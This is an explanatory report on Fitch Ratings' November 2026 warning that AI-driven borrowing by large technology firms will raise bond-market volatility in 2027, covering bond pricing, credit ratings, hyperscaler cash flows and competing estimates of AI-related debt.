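# Fitch Ratings' November 2026 warning that Big Tech's AI borrowing will make bond markets more volatile in 2027

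## What is bond market volatility, and what does a rating agency do?

Fitch Ratings is one of three large companies that judge whether borrowers will repay their debts. On November 17, 2026, it warned that the biggest technology firms' borrowing to pay for artificial intelligence would make bond markets more volatile in 2027. These firms used to borrow little. Eufinger and Sakasai (2026) report in *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* that yearly bond sales by the five largest jumped from $20 billion to $109 billion in 2025. Fitch's warning about volatility is about the prices at which investors trade such bonds, which can swing a good deal even in a year when every borrower pays on time.

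### How a bond's price moves

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. The borrower promises fixed interest payments and, on a set date, the return of the sum borrowed. Since the payments are fixed, only the price can adjust when conditions change. For example, if a bond will pay $105 in one year, a buyer who pays $100 for it earns 5%. If investors start to want 6%, the price has to fall to about $99.06, because $99.06 plus 6% is $105. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by paying today's price and holding the bond to the end, provided the borrower pays in full. Price and yield move in opposite directions, so a report that yields rose also means that bond prices fell.

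A company's yield has two parts:

corporate yield = government yield + credit spread

The first part is the yield on a government bond of similar maturity, which for dollar bonds is a US Treasury. The credit spread is the extra yield investors want for lending to a company instead. Traders quote it in basis points, each one hundredth of a percentage point. Eufinger and Sakasai note that when Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, its 30-year bond paid 98 basis points more than Treasuries and its 40-year bond paid 110 more. If 30-year Treasuries yielded 4.5%, a spread of 98 basis points would bring the bond's yield to 5.48%.

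The spread compensates investors for the risk of default and the difficulty of selling a corporate bond quickly. It also reflects how many similar bonds are for sale, so spreads can widen even for companies that almost nobody expects to default. Stephen Snowden, head of fixed income at the fund manager Artemis, described this in late 2025 in Portfolio Adviser's *AI debt issuance is ‘transforming’ the corporate bond market*. He said some technology firms' bonds had traded only 20 basis points above government bonds when the firms had very little debt, but no longer did. He attributed the change to the record size of the new bond sales and the firms' heavier debts, though he judged that their balance sheets could support the borrowing.

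A corporate bond can lose value because government yields rise, which lowers the price of nearly every bond, or because its own spread widens, which may affect only the bonds of one company or industry.

How much value it loses depends on its duration, which is roughly the percentage by which the price falls when the yield rises by one percentage point:

percentage change in price ≈ −duration × change in yield, in percentage points

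For a bond with a duration of 8, a rise of 0.5 percentage points in yield cuts the price by about 4%, so a $1,000 holding falls to about $960. The loss is the same whether the rise comes from the government yield or the spread.

Longer-term bonds have longer durations because more of their fixed payments lie far in the future. Amazon's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2026), which summarizes a bond sale on June 8, includes notes due in 2029 with 3.4% interest and notes due in 2056 with 5%. At a price close to face value, the standard formula gives the 2029 notes a duration of a little under 3 and the 2056 notes a duration of about 15. A half-point rise in yields therefore takes about 1.4% off the price of the short notes and more than 7% off the long ones. (The rule is approximate. It works best for small moves and slightly overstates the loss on the long notes.) Eufinger and Sakasai find that technology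 firms' long-dated borrowing has substantially lengthened the duration of the market for highly rated corporate debt. If that is right, a given rise in yields now costs investors in that market more than it used to.

### What volatility measures

Volatility is how much a price, yield or spread moves from day to day, regardless of its level. The two invented years below show the difference between volatility and level, each with five readings instead of the 250 or so in a real trading year.

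| Spread, in basis points | Start | March | June | September | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm year | 80 | 82 | 80 | 78 | 80 |
| Rough year | 80 | 110 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

Both years start and end at 80, and the five readings average 80 in both, but the typical move from one reading to the next is 2 basis points in the calm year and 25 in the rough one. Analysts more often use the standard deviation of the changes, which gives extra weight to large moves. It is 2 basis points in the calm year and 30 in the rough one.

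An investor who held on through the rough year ended up with the same result as the calm-year investor. But a fund that had to sell in March took a loss, because the extra 30 basis points of spread had cut the value of its bonds, which had a duration of 8, by about 2.4%. A company that had to borrow $10 billion that month would have paid about $30 million more in interest every year for the life of the bond. Both could lose money without any borrower defaulting. Conversely, a spread that stays at 400 basis points all year indicates a risky borrower but has almost no volatility.

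### What the agencies publish

Fitch, S&P Global Ratings and Moody's Ratings grade borrowers and their bonds. Analysts study a company's accounts, often with private information from its management, and a committee decides the grade. Fitch Ratings' *Rating Definitions* (2024) describes a grade as a forward-looking opinion on a borrower's relative ability to meet its financial commitments. "Relative" means that the grades rank borrowers from safer to less safe. Fitch does not attach a particular probability of default to any grade.

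Fitch and S&P use the same letter grades, which run from AAA at the top through AA, A, BBB, BB and lower grades to D, for default. A plus or minus marks smaller steps, called notches, within most grades. Moody's writes Aaa, Aa, A and Baa and numbers the notches 1 to 3, so its Baa2 corresponds to BBB. Ratings of BBB- or higher (Baa3 or higher at Moody's) are investment grade, which means relatively low to moderate credit risk. Anything lower is speculative grade, or "junk". Many funds and bond indices restrict or exclude junk debt, so a company downgraded to junk can lose a large class of buyers at once.

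Usually the borrower pays for its own rating, while investors pay for subscriptions to the agencies' research. This gives an agency a commercial reason to please the companies it grades, which critics strongly objected to after top-rated mortgage securities collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. Charging investors instead would not fully solve the problem. *Richard Hunter explains ... Ratings*, a short guide from the trade publication Risk.net, notes that some investors would like a rating to be too low, so that the borrower has to pay more interest, while others would like it too high, so that their rules let them hold a bond with a better yield.

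Besides ratings, the agencies publish several weaker kinds of statement, which news reports often confuse. A rating outlook indicates where a rating may move over the next one to two years. Fitch labels it positive, negative or stable, or occasionally "evolving" when strong trends conflict. A negative outlook does not make a cut inevitable, and Fitch can also cut a rating whose outlook is stable. When a specific event, such as a merger, makes a rating change more likely, Fitch places the rating on Rating Watch, which it usually resolves fairly soon. In a general risk report, the loosest kind of statement, analysts describe a pressure on an industry or market without changing any company's rating or outlook.

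S&P's 2026 statements about technology firms include a downgrade, a general warning and an outlook change. On July 9 it downgraded the software and cloud company Oracle from BBB to BBB-, according to PPC Land's *S&P cuts Oracle to BBB- as AI buildout widens cash deficit* (2026). On October 19 it estimated that the largest firms probably had more AI-linked liabilities than were then known, but its top analyst for the sector saw no need to change any ratings at that point, according to Jones (2026), in *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*. Later that month S&P kept Meta's rating at AA- but changed the outlook to negative. An outlook change is easily confused with a downgrade. *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026), a story by the news agency IANS, uses the phrase "downgrade decision" although the rating had not changed.

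Fitch's warning of November 17 is one of its general reports. It doesn't imply a downgrade, because Fitch's definitions put market prices outside the scope of its ratings. A Fitch rating carries no opinion on the market value of a borrower's securities or on "the likelihood that this value may change". It also excludes the risk of losses from changing interest rates or from bonds becoming hard to sell. Volatility consists of changes in market value, so Fitch could expect a very volatile bond market in 2027 and leave every technology firm's rating unchanged without contradiction. The warning doesn't imply a default either. A default is a failure to pay what is due, and a fall in a bond's price reduces neither what the borrower owes nor its capacity to pay.

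Fitch does take market risk into account where it affects a borrower's ability to pay or refinance its debts. A company that must keep selling bonds to finish its data centers has a serious problem if buyers demand much higher yields for months. That risk is remote for Microsoft, which Eufinger and Sakasai expect to keep a comfortable margin between its cash flow and its investment. It is much more immediate for Oracle, because they put its planned investment for 2026 at about twice its operating cash flow.

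Bond prices can also move a lot before ratings change. Ranganathan reported in *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy* in August 2026 that a sell-off had pushed yields on Oracle's bonds to between 7% and 8%, which is more typical of junk bonds. The yearly price of a credit default swap on Oracle, a contract that pays out if the company defaults, had reached 215 basis points, the highest in 18 years, compared with about 80 for its peers. All three agencies still rated Oracle investment grade. Investors who sold during the slump lost money even though Oracle was still paying its debts.

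### The hyperscalers and their ratings

The companies behind the borrowing are called hyperscalers, meaning firms that run cloud data centers on the largest scale. Almost every list includes Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, but the lists differ beyond those five. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) adds SpaceX, a rocket company that also has an AI business and sells computing power. Moody's adds CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI computing. The index firm MSCI counts Apple, according to a footnote in its *What Has the AI Sell-Off Looked like for Credit?* KBRA, a smaller rating agency, does not use the term "hyperscaler" in its *AI Credit* and instead tracks an "AI-7" of the same five plus the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom.

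No official body defines the term, and analysts choose which companies to include based on what they are studying. An analyst studying where AI money is at risk has good reason to include Nvidia, but one studying who builds data centers has little, since Nvidia mostly sells the chips that go into them. The choice affects the totals. S&P projects that its six companies' capital expenditure, the money they spend on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, will exceed $1.3 trillion by 2027. Moody's expects more than $1 trillion in 2027 from its own six, according to 界面新闻's Chinese-language report *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元，融资风险向贷款机构转移* (2026). The two figures cover different companies, so the gap between them doesn't show that the agencies disagree about the same firms.

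Adding a company can also change the credit quality of the group. CoreWeave's rating at Moody's in July 2026 was Ba3, according to a market report on Webull, which is three notches below investment grade. The usual five and SpaceX are all investment grade, though they are spread across most of that range:

| Company | S&P rating and outlook | Moody's rating and outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA, stable | Aaa, stable |
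| Alphabet | AA+, stable | Aa2, stable |
| Amazon | AA, stable | A1, positive |
| Meta | AA-, negative | Aa3, stable |
| SpaceX | BBB, stable | Baa1, stable |
| Oracle | BBB-, stable | Baa2, negative |

These entries date from different times. S&P's grades for Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon come from Markets Media Europe's *Ratings & Analysis* (2026), published before the Oracle cut in July, and in October S&P's analyst saw no reason to change them. Moody's entries for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta date from February. SpaceX received its first ratings in June, just after it listed on the stock market, according to *SpaceX獲標普穆迪惠譽投資級評級* in the Hong Kong financial daily 信報財經新聞. Its shares were then falling from a record high, Euronews reported in *SpaceX lands investment-grade credit ratings as shares tumble from record high* (2026).

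The agencies do not always agree. Amazon's term sheet in June listed ratings at three different levels: AA from S&P, AA- from Fitch and A1 from Moody's. Fitch gave SpaceX BBB+, level with Moody's and a notch above S&P. Fitch and Moody's both reviewed Oracle on November 2 and left their ratings a notch above S&P's. Moody's kept its negative outlook, as 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026) reported. Fitch, which published its bond market warning fifteen days later, affirmed its BBB rating with a stable outlook and judged that Oracle had adequate financial flexibility, according to 东方财富网's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026).

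## What did Fitch say, and how did its view develop during 2026?

On November 17, Fitch warned that AI-related borrowing would make bond markets more volatile in 2027. That central claim doesn't specify which firms Fitch meant, whether government bonds would swing more as well as corporate ones, how large the swings would be, or why Fitch expected them. Fitch's full text may well answer these questions. Its earlier reports can't, because they dealt with different risks, and their figures and reasons can't be assumed to apply to the November warning. But they do show that Fitch's view of AI became more negative over the preceding year, while its forecast for American borrowers in general stayed fairly calm.

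### July: an AI correction becomes a leading credit risk

Fitch publishes a quarterly Global Risk Outlook on what could go wrong for borrowers around the world, and the series already covered AI before 2026. Fitch Ratings' *Global Risk Outlook 4Q25* (2025) said that the booms in AI investment and private credit, which is lending by investment funds directly to companies, had both increased concerns about a shock that would spread to the wider financial system and to other industries.

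By late July 2026, Fitch had gone further and, in its third-quarter outlook, named a possible AI market correction as one of the biggest credit risks facing the global economy, according to The Next Web's *An AI correction is now a top global credit risk, Fitch says*. A correction is a substantial fall in market prices, here mainly the share prices of companies whose value depends on AI.

A fall in share prices can cause credit problems only indirectly, because nobody has promised to repay shareholders. Companies may respond by cancelling orders, and their suppliers may then struggle to pay their debts. The fall can also hurt businesses unrelated to AI if households spend less because their savings have shrunk. The Next Web describes this sort of entanglement as the core of Fitch's argument. According to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026), Fitch judged the "exposure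 of the economy and overall capital market to such a correction" to be significant.

As part of its evidence, Fitch cited the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, which had climbed close to its levels in the dotcom boom of the late 1990s. This ratio divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted profits over the previous ten years, so that one good or bad year doesn't distort it. When the ratio is high, investors are paying a lot for each dollar of past profit, usually because they expect much bigger profits later. Prices could fall a long way if those profits come to look less likely.

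The rest of the evidence was about debt and spending. American companies had issued 26% more bonds in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Fitch also cited $182 billion of investment-grade bonds from six firms, and capital expenditure of about $700 billion at four. (The two groups are different, so dividing one figure by the other would not show how much of the spending was paid for with debt.)

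Carrier Management called this the bluntest warning so far from any major ratings firm. The warning came during another slump in Asia's AI-linked shares, as investors worried about who was paying for the spending boom and about growing competition from China. Fitch said that a correction could happen and that the damage would spread widely if it did, but it did not predict one.

### October: higher interest rates and worsening risks

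The next outlook, on October 28, was gloomier. Zengin Okay (2026) reported for the Turkish news agency Anadolu that all the main risks Fitch had identified had worsened during the third quarter. Besides AI, Fitch pointed to tighter financing conditions and to tensions in the Middle East that were keeping energy prices high.

Fitch also changed its interest rate forecasts. In July it expected a US policy rate, the short-term rate set by the Federal Reserve, of 3.75%. By October it expected 4.25% throughout 2027. The Fed, the US central bank, had become more willing to raise rates under a new chair, and in September it voted unanimously for its first increase in three years. The Fed quotes its rate as a range, which stood at 3.75% to 4% in late October, and Fitch's forecasts appear to refer to the upper end. If so, the July forecast implied no increases, assuming September's was the usual quarter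 point, and the October forecast implied one more after September's.

In October, Fitch's base case, the outcome it considered most likely, was that bond yields would settle down. It forecast that the 10-year Treasury yield, a benchmark for longer-term borrowing costs, would fall modestly to 4.8% at the end of 2027. So the agency was not forecasting a slump in government bonds.

Fitch did see a risk that yields would be higher than forecast. One possible cause was disruption to oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow sea route out of the Persian Gulf. If the disruption lasted beyond the first quarter of 2027, oil could cost more than Fitch assumed. More expensive oil tends to raise inflation, which gives the Fed a reason to keep interest rates high and leads investors to demand higher yields. Zengin Okay also reports that Fitch attributed the recent rise in yields to higher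 real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. This suggests that investors wanted a better return as well as protection against rising prices.

Fitch warned that spending on AI infrastructure could outrun sustainable demand and then fall sharply, according to *惠誉警告称，人工智能热潮和收益率上升威胁全球市场* (2026), a brief item from the Chinese business news service Yicai. Companies are building data centers because they expect large revenues from AI over many years, and they could cut their investment quickly if they came to expect much less. Fitch thought such a cut could hurt companies throughout the AI supply chain, as well as the wider capital markets.

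In its US credit outlook, reported a day later, Fitch said that stiffer competition and cheaper open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, could lead companies to reconsider their investment plans over the next one to three years. If customers can get something nearly as good for much less, firms that sell AI services have to lower their prices, and an expensive data center becomes harder to justify. Fitch's time frame runs to late 2029, so spending could hold up throughout 2027 and its concern could still prove right.

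### Why Fitch still called the US outlook benign

The US outlook was much calmer. Times of Oman's *US credit outlook remains broadly benign despite higher rates, AI funding risks* (2026) reported on October 29 that Fitch had raised its forecasts for US economic growth by 0.2 percentage points, to 2.1% in both 2026 and 2027. Credit spreads on investment-grade bonds were near their lowest in several years.

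This is compatible with the Global Risk Outlook from the day before. The US outlook describes what Fitch thinks is most likely to happen to American borrowers, while the Global Risk Outlook surveys what could make things turn out worse. The list of dangers can grow while the most likely outcome stays the same.

Fitch also set out an adverse scenario in which a fall in AI-related share prices causes a US recession. The economy shrinks by 0.6% in 2027, 2.7 percentage points below the base case of 2.1% growth. If, for illustration, this scenario had a one-in-five chance and the base case had a four-in-five chance, average growth across the two would be about 1.6%, but the most likely figure would still be 2.1%. Doubling the chance of the adverse scenario to two in five would not change the base case, even though lenders would have much more to worry about.

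The word "broadly" also covers large differences between borrowers. Prices of debt rated CCC, close to the bottom of the scale, had fallen sharply, and its spreads had widened by around 480 basis points since the start of the year, according to Times of Oman. Among companies that borrow from private credit funds, 6.3% had defaulted in the twelve months to September, a record in Fitch's figures. Fitch also expected the default rate on leveraged loans, which go to companies that already carry heavy debts, to rise towards 4.5% by the end of the year. These defaults are concentrated among weaker companies than the hyperscalers, nearly all of which are investment grade. Fitch expected higher interest rates and AI-related funding needs to test low-rated borrowers and those most sensitive to interest rates.

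Fitch's benign outlook depends partly on AI spending continuing. Fitch attributed its better growth forecast to resilient consumer spending and to private investment driven by AI. Private investment related to information technology had grown by around 18% in the year to the second quarter, and Fitch expected economy-wide fixed investment to grow by 4.6% in 2027. A sharp cut in AI spending would therefore remove one of the main supports of the base case just when lenders were taking losses.

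### What was new in November

Parts of the November warning had already appeared in October. Anadolu's headline for Zengin Okay's story mentioned AI, market volatility and 2027 together, which makes the October outlook easy to mistake for the later warning. Fitch's US outlook also named two influences on funding conditions, the large supply of Treasury bonds and rising borrowing by big technology companies to pay for AI.

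According to that outlook, total US issuance of bonds and similar debt rose by 10.4% in the first nine months of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Corporate bond issuance rose by 24.5%, slightly less than the 26% Fitch had given for the first half. If both corporate figures count the same bonds, and about a third of the nine-month total for 2025 came in the third quarter, issuance in the third quarter of 2026 was about 21% or 22% higher than a year before. Neither higher interest rates nor July's slump in AI shares had slowed corporate borrowing much.

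Fitch's new claim on November 17 was that this borrowing would make bond markets more volatile in 2027. In July and October, the main danger it saw in AI was that if investors or companies lost faith in AI profits, share prices and spending would fall and the damage would spread. The November forecast doesn't depend on a loss of faith, since the borrowing could unsettle bond prices even if the AI spending paid off. It is also easier to check than the earlier warnings because it is unconditional and applies to a specific year.

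Fitch's warning about volatility was in addition to its forecasts for the level of interest rates. On November 24 Fitch published a "neutral" 2027 outlook for governments as borrowers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Fitch sets neutral global sovereign outlook for 2027*. It expected the world economy to grow by about 2.5%. Assuming that tensions between the United States and Iran would ease somewhat, it expected lower oil prices to help bring inflation down. It also expected bond yields to stay above their 2026 average, which would raise governments' interest bills as they replaced old debt.

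The forecast that yields would average more in 2027 than in 2026 and October's forecast that the 10-year Treasury yield would fall can both be right. Yields had risen during 2026, so by late in the year they could be well above the year's average. They could then decline in 2027 and still average more than in 2026. Neither forecast covers volatility, the subject of the November 17 warning.

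## How much are the technology firms borrowing, and why?

The hyperscalers are very profitable, and until recently most of them could pay for their data centers with cash from their businesses. They now borrow because their capital expenditure has outgrown that cash. Published totals for AI-related borrowing in 2026 range from about $230 billion to more than $680 billion, mainly because analysts count different companies and kinds of debt.

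### Why profitable companies need to borrow

Operating cash flow is the cash that a company's ordinary business brings in after it has paid its staff, suppliers and taxes. Free cash flow is what remains after capital expenditure:

free cash flow = operating cash flow − capital expenditure

If the result is negative, the company has to cover the shortfall by spending its savings, selling assets or new shares, or borrowing.

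Amazon's free cash flow turned negative in 2026 even though its business was growing quickly. *Amazon.com Announces Third Quarter Results* (2026) reports operating cash flow of $168.3 billion for the twelve months to September 30, up 29% from a year earlier. But yearly purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, mostly because of AI, which left free cash flow at minus $42.4 billion.

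| Twelve months to | Operating cash flow | Net purchases of property and equipment | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $130.7 billion | $115.9 billion | $14.8 billion |
| March 2026 | $148.5 billion | $147.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |

The March figures come from Amazon's first-quarter results, and the purchases are operating cash flow minus free cash flow. In the six months between the last two rows, yearly operating cash flow rose by about $20 billion and yearly purchases by about $63 billion. As recently as 2024, Amazon had $38.2 billion of free cash flow.

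Amazon was profitable, and its third-quarter operating margin of 13.9% was the highest in its history. Profit and cash differ because accountants spread the cost of a long-lived asset over the years the company uses it, while the seller usually wants payment at once. A company that buys $6 billion of servers and uses them for six years spends $6 billion in cash in the first year, but its profit that year falls by only about $1 billion. A company that keeps increasing its investment can therefore report record profits and still run short of cash.

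In February, Amazon planned to invest about $200 billion in 2026, up from the $128 billion it spent in 2025. It raised the plan to $220 billion in July, and in late October its chief executive, Andy Jassy, still expected to spend that much, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. The plan also covers robots and satellites, so not all of the money goes to AI. Jassy justifies the spending by saying that customers use new computing capacity almost as fast as Amazon installs it. Sales at its cloud business grew by 39.3% in the third quarter, and he expects growth of about 40% in each of the next two years. Borrowing lets Amazon build in time to serve the customers he expects, whom it would have to turn away if it waited until it could pay in cash, but if he is wrong about demand, Amazon will be left with debt and data centers it can't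 fill.

The gap between Amazon's operating cash flow and its capital expenditure will probably widen in 2027. Yicai reported on November 6 that investors generally expect the company's capital expenditure to pass $300 billion that year. If operating cash flow grew by another 29%, to about $217 billion, it would still be about $83 billion short of that $300 billion.

Other hyperscalers are in a similar position. Alphabet had negative free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026 for the first time since going public, according to 中财网's *高盛预测2027年科技巨头AI投资35%靠债务* (2026), a Chinese summary of Goldman Sachs research. It burned through more cash in the third quarter, as its purchases of property and equipment exceeded $51 billion. Goldman put the usual five hyperscalers' combined capital expenditure at $405 billion in 2025 and forecast $750 billion for 2026. Amazon's plan is a little under 30% of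 that forecast.

A firm can be short of cash and still be able to repay its debts. Matt Brill, who manages investment-grade bonds at the fund company Invesco, writes in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026) that the hyperscalers' debts have grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024. Their EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax and the gradual write-down of assets, has grown by $323 billion. The extra debt is therefore only a little more than one year of the extra earnings, which is a light burden by most lenders' standards. But this comparison makes the firms' finances look stronger than they are, because EBITDA leaves out capital expenditure, which is the reason they are short of cash.

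Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and to turn positive by 2029. Their need to borrow could start to shrink in 2028. This forecast depends on capital expenditure growing more slowly and on EBITDA growing by 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, which would more than double it. Invesco may own these companies' bonds, so Brill isn't a neutral observer.

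### Who has sold bonds in 2026

Brill published these figures for bond sales in 2026 on November 30:

| Company | Dollar bonds | Bonds in other currencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $63 billion | about $36 billion | about $99 billion |
| Alphabet | $45 billion | about $35 billion | about $80 billion |
| Meta | $25 billion | none listed | $25 billion |
| Oracle | $25 billion | none listed | $25 billion |
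| Microsoft | none | none | none |
| All five | $158 billion | about $71 billion | about $229 billion |

The often-quoted figure of $63 billion for Amazon's bond sales leaves out bonds in currencies other than the dollar, which make up more than a third of what it sold. In September Amazon issued bonds in British pounds for the first time, according to Yicai. Selling bonds in other currencies lets a company reach investors who prefer their own currency, so it doesn't have to sell all its bonds in the dollar market.

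Amazon's bond sales were also more than twice its free cash outflow, although the two figures cover slightly different periods. Free cash flow leaves out cash spent repaying old debts and buying stakes in other companies, such as the AI developer Anthropic. A company that expects bigger bills next year may also borrow early.

### Why the totals for 2026 differ

Several other estimates are much higher. Yicai's article gives S&P's count of bond sales. 卜's *高盛警告：AI债务市场进入“风暴眼”*, published in September by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports an estimate by Michael Cembalest of the bank JPMorgan. *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives the news agency AFP's figure for the whole technology sector. The broadest count is in the Federal Reserve's November financial stability report, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *The Fed's first close look at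 the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*.

| Source | What it covers | Period in 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brill | Bonds sold by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle | To late November | about $229 billion |
| S&P, in Yicai | Bonds sold by the leading cloud companies | First three quarters | nearly $300 billion |
| JPMorgan, in 卜 | Debt of the five hyperscalers and Nvidia, including separate companies that own leased data centers | To about September | about $320 billion |
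| AFP, in The Straits Times | Technology sector borrowing | First nine months | about $500 billion |
| The Fed, in Lichtenberg | Debt tied to advanced computing, whoever the borrower is | To October | more than $680 billion |

These totals overlap, so adding them together would count some debt more than once. Each of the other totals probably includes most of Brill's $229 billion. JPMorgan's is larger partly because it includes Nvidia and the companies set up to own data centers. S&P's may include SpaceX, which is in its usual group of six. The Fed's analysis is much broader and, as 樊 (2026) explains in *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值*, includes private loans, structured credit (debt backed by a pool of assets or contracts) and project finance, in which lenders rely on the income from a single project.

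AFP's figure is the hardest to interpret, because AFP doesn't define the sector or the kinds of debt it counts. AFP names Microsoft among the borrowers, though Microsoft sold no bonds in Brill's count. The total may include debt other than bonds, or AFP may have loosely listed the big spenders as borrowers.

The narrow counts, which include Fitch's July figure of $182 billion, better show how many hyperscaler bonds investors have had to absorb. The Fed's total is a better guide to how much lending depends on AI. The Fed also found that advanced computing accounted for about 31% of the investment-grade debt issued by companies outside finance in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. Chris Della Fave of Post Oak Group, a fundraising adviser, gave AFP a lower share of 25%, but he was comparing AI borrowing with all corporate bonds.

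Analysts also disagreed about how much the firms would borrow late in the year. S&P expected the leading cloud companies to sell more than $400 billion of bonds in 2026, which would require over $100 billion in the fourth quarter. Jeffrey Papai, a credit trader at Goldman, expected the quietest stretch since the building boom began, with only one more large hyperscaler sale. Brill's figures fit Papai's view better. Goldman had counted $194 billion of bonds from the five hyperscalers by the end of June. If its count is comparable with Brill's, the firms sold only about $35 billion over the following five months.

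### How much they may borrow in 2027

Goldman is also the source of the most widely quoted forecasts for 2027. In July, according to 中财网, it forecast how much the five hyperscalers would invest and how much of that they would pay for with investment-grade bonds sold anywhere in the world:

| Year | Capital expenditure | Bond sales | Bonds as a share of capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $405 billion | $108 billion | 26% |
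| 2026 (forecast) | $750 billion | about $250 billion | about 33% |
| 2027 (forecast) | nearly $1.2 trillion | about $400 billion | 35% |

Most of the expected increase in bond sales comes from higher spending. Even if bonds continued to pay for only 26% of that spending, sales would reach about $310 billion in 2027.

By November, Goldman was forecasting that the hyperscalers would borrow $420 billion in 2027, more than 60% above its estimate for 2026, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026), in *美科技巨头隐性债务风险令市场担忧*. Its July forecast was only slightly lower. Earlier in November, Yicai reported that Goldman's credit strategists had recently raised their forecasts of hyperscaler borrowing.

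Papai's own figure of about $340 billion looks much lower, even though it includes chipmakers. He described it as a rough extrapolation, not the bank's official forecast. He assumed that the hyperscalers would invest about $930 billion and borrow 37.5% of it, or roughly $350 billion, with about 70% of the borrowing in dollars. He also assumed that chipmakers would sell another $50 billion to $75 billion of bonds. Those assumptions imply sales of about $295 billion to $320 billion in dollars, or $400 billion to $425 billion in all currencies. So his $340 billion probably refers mainly to dollar bonds, and he and the bank's strategists may not disagree much.

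AFP attributed a far larger number to Goldman, $1.2 trillion of technology borrowing in 2027. This is close to the bank's July forecast for the five firms' capital expenditure, so AFP may have mistaken spending for borrowing. Goldman may also have made a separate forecast for the whole sector. At the pace AFP reported for the first nine months, the sector would borrow about $670 billion in 2026, and $1.2 trillion would be a rise of about 80%. Because its scope is unclear, the figure is a poor guide to how many bonds the hyperscalers will issue.

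All these forecasts depend heavily on capital expenditure, which analysts have had trouble predicting. Earlier in 2026, the bond fund manager PIMCO cited an average analyst forecast of $870 billion for the five largest hyperscalers in 2027, about $330 billion less than Goldman expected in July. If bonds pay for 35% of capital expenditure, that difference amounts to about $115 billion of bonds.

Very little of the new debt will replace old debt. Papai noted that only about $45 billion of the hyperscalers' and chipmakers' bonds fall due in 2027 and 2028 combined. When a bank sells $10 billion of bonds while repaying $10 billion, investors can use the repayment to buy the new bonds. Most of the technology firms' new bonds will instead add to the amount of their debt that investors hold.

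### Borrowing that the bond totals leave out

Goldman's July forecast excluded leases, debt raised with partners, and borrowing by other companies in the AI supply chain, all of which are large. According to Xinhua, Morgan Stanley estimated that data centers worldwide would need about $2.9 trillion of capital expenditure from 2025 to 2028, of which the hyperscalers' own cash flow could cover about $1.4 trillion. The remaining $1.5 trillion or so would have to come from bonds, private loans and other outside money.

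One alternative is a loan secured on hardware, which the lender can seize if the borrower stops paying. Yicai reported that Amazon has announced a financing arrangement of up to $80 billion secured on the equipment it buys. That is almost as much as the bonds Brill counted for Amazon in 2026.

Computer chips are awkward collateral because a newer generation can quickly make them less valuable. Chipmakers therefore often guarantee what the chips will be worth later, which helps AI companies borrow the money to buy them. For example, if a lender counts on selling a set of used chips for $3 billion but gets only $2 billion, the chipmaker would pay the missing $1 billion. The guarantee lets the chipmaker sell more chips today, but exposes it to losses if demand for old chips collapses.

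In a leasing arrangement, a developer or a company created for a single project borrows to build a data center, and a hyperscaler signs a long lease on it. Lenders will finance a little-known borrower because they expect a highly rated tenant to pay the rent. In a joint venture, the technology firm also owns part of the project company, alongside outside investors. The construction debt often stays off the technology firm's balance sheet, at least at first.

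A large company may also promise to pay if a weaker tenant doesn't. Yicai gives the example of Fluidstack, a startup that serves large AI customers with computing capacity rented from TeraWulf, which builds and runs data centers. Alphabet backs part of Fluidstack's lease payments and received a stake in TeraWulf. Alphabet doesn't borrow anything in this arrangement, but its backing helps companies raise money when they would otherwise struggle to do so.

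A much larger version is under way at a former uranium enrichment site in Ohio. SB Energy, controlled by the Japanese investor SoftBank, is building the campus, OpenAI will rent it, and Nvidia will supply the chips. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that in August Nvidia also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion if OpenAI becomes insolvent or fails to pay. The guarantee takes effect as the leases begin and shrinks over 20 years.

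Technology firms can also buy computing power from smaller cloud companies, which borrow to install the equipment. The technology firms then don't have to pay for the hardware up front, but they commit to years of payments. If demand for AI slows and customers cut back when their contracts allow it, the smaller companies may be left with aging chips and debts they can't repay.

### Why $4.49 trillion of commitments is not all debt

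In November JPMorgan estimated that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and other leading AI firms had about $4.49 trillion of commitments in purchase contracts, guarantees and leases that had not started. Their recorded long-term debt and lease liabilities were about $758 billion, Xinhua reported. The commitments are nearly six times as large, but they are a very different kind of obligation from recorded debt and lease liabilities.

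The Fed's similar estimate is easier to examine. For seven firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle), it found more than $1 trillion in leases yet to start and more than $2 trillion in guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, which oblige a customer to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. Cape Fear Advisors, which publishes a financial newsletter, rebuilt the total from the companies' filings for dates around June 30:

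| Type of commitment | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | 61% |
| Leases yet to start | $1.14 trillion | 36% |
| Guarantees for other companies | $115 billion | 4% |
| Total | $3.18 trillion | |

JPMorgan may have reached a higher number because it used later accounts, included more companies or counted more kinds of contract.

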